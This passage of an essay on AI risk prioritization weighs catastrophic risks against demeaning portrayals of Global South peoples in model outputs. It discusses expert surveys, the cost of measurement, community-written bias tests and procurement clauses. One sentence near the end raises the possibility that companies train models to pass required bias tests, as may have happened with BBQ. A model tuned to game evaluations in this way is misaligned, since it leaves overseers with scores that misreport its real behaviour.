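None of this settles whether the lower priority is a mistake. Silva and Oduro cite work by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that traces the intellectual roots of AI safety to eugenics. Even if that history is accurate, a ranking of risks with bad origins can still be correct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google until 2023, defended the ranking when Rolling Stone asked him about the risks that Gebru had raised, calling the possibility of AI replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

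The full argument has three steps:

1. Effort is scarce and should go where expected harm is greatest.
2. Catastrophic misuse or loss of control has a greater expected harm than demeaning portrayals.
3. So portrayals should come second.

The first step is close to standard practice in risk management, which ranks risks by likelihood times impact. But the largest harm isn't always the one that extra money reduces most. Suppose cyberattacks have an expected harm of 10,000 units and portrayals 300, and another million dollars could reduce the harm from cyberattacks by 0.1% or the harm from portrayals by 5%. The money would prevent 10 units of harm if spent on cyberattacks and 15 if spent on portrayals.

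Finding lopsided portrayals can be very cheap. Nguyen and colleagues generated 292,500 stories to see who helps whom. At 150 tokens a story and $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $440, plus analysis. A defender of the current priorities can reply that correcting a model is much harder than testing it, as in Col and Chan's failed attempt to retrain two small models. Spending to prevent cyberattacks may also achieve far more than 0.1%. These are good replies, but developers could check the facts they depend on.

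Expert opinion gives the second step some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts about 24 risks. Over three rounds, the experts could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. They rated five risks most severe: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody took extra precautions.

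Discrimination was not among the experts' top five risks. But they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical precautions, so the figures are not evidence that any of them is trivial. The figures may reflect the scale more than the risks, since the scale treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

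Critics of the current priorities can point to the number of users. In the earlier example, Ghanaian pupils lost 880 recommendations for an advanced class per million readers of skewed stories, which would be 880,000 for a billion readers. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, so the two harms are equal only if one death is as bad as 88 lost recommendations. Most people would think a death much worse than that, so on these numbers even a billion users don't overturn the second step. The effect on readers in that example is also invented, and if the true effect is zero, the number of users makes no difference.

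A better reason to doubt the second step is that these harms accumulate. Silva and Oduro argue that Europeans used the belief in Black inferiority to justify slavery and colonial rule, which were themselves catastrophes. On this view, demeaning portrayals help cause catastrophes, so weighing a single lost recommendation against a death is the wrong comparison. The best answer is that those beliefs did their damage alongside armies, laws and profits. Chatbots would be adding to a large existing stock of such portrayals, and nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

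The evidence is thin for both representational harms and AI catastrophe. No experiment has tested how AI portrayals of colonised peoples affect readers, and estimates of the probability of a catastrophe also rest on judgement. But developers can measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and OpenAI tightened its security when GPT-6 Astra came close to the company's highest threshold. Waiting for proof of a catastrophe would also be far more dangerous than waiting for proof that stories change readers' attitudes, which a large experiment could test within a year.

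The conclusion also depends on all the work competing for the same resources, and much of it doesn't. A virologist who tests models' knowledge of pathogens can't easily judge which surnames imply caste, and universities and governments pay for many of the tests of how models portray people. Some resources are shared, such as executives' attention, the weeks before a release and the number of behaviours that post-training can change without side effects. A new test that could block a release would compete for all of these, but publishing a measurement would take up very little of them.

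The argument therefore justifies giving catastrophic risks priority in release decisions, but not leaving portrayals unmeasured, because measuring them takes few resources and would help to show whether the second step is true.

### Proposals and trials

The best-tested proposal is to have affected communities write the tests. The Latin American collection HESEIA and Google's Amplify Initiative in Africa both did this. HESEIA found stereotypes that models fail to recognise, which suggests that the approach works. The trials have not shown that developers will act on the results, since no company has announced a minimum score on such a test.

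Another proposal is to pay regional evaluators to test models regularly. Singapore's exercise came closest to this, but a single exercise can't detect changes like the one Zajko found in DALL-E 3. He therefore wants independent researchers to document outputs systematically, including forms of inequality specific to non-Western societies.

The new US purchasing clause already requires reporting on bias, though its designers probably didn't have these harms in mind. Will reports that a supplier must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. The government may also run its own automated tests. A buyer in Brazil or Nigeria could copy both provisions, testing models on paired stories about nationalities instead of paired political essays. However, companies might train their models to pass the required test, as may have happened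 with BBQ, and governments might define bias to suit themselves.

Global South governments had a chance to set priorities in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The earlier summits were in Britain, South Korea and France. India's programme focused on access, including access to computing power, skills and services in more languages. Indian and foreign AI companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit, including one to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultural contexts. These evaluations could cover how models portray people and cultures, but a company could also fulfil the commitment by testing whether its model answers correctly in Hindi.

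The emphasis on access partly supports those who rank portrayals lower, since a government representing over a billion people in the Global South put other things first. But governments don't always speak for the people whom models portray worst. Dalits in India may want tests for caste bias more than their government does, and Kurds have no state to request such tests on their behalf.
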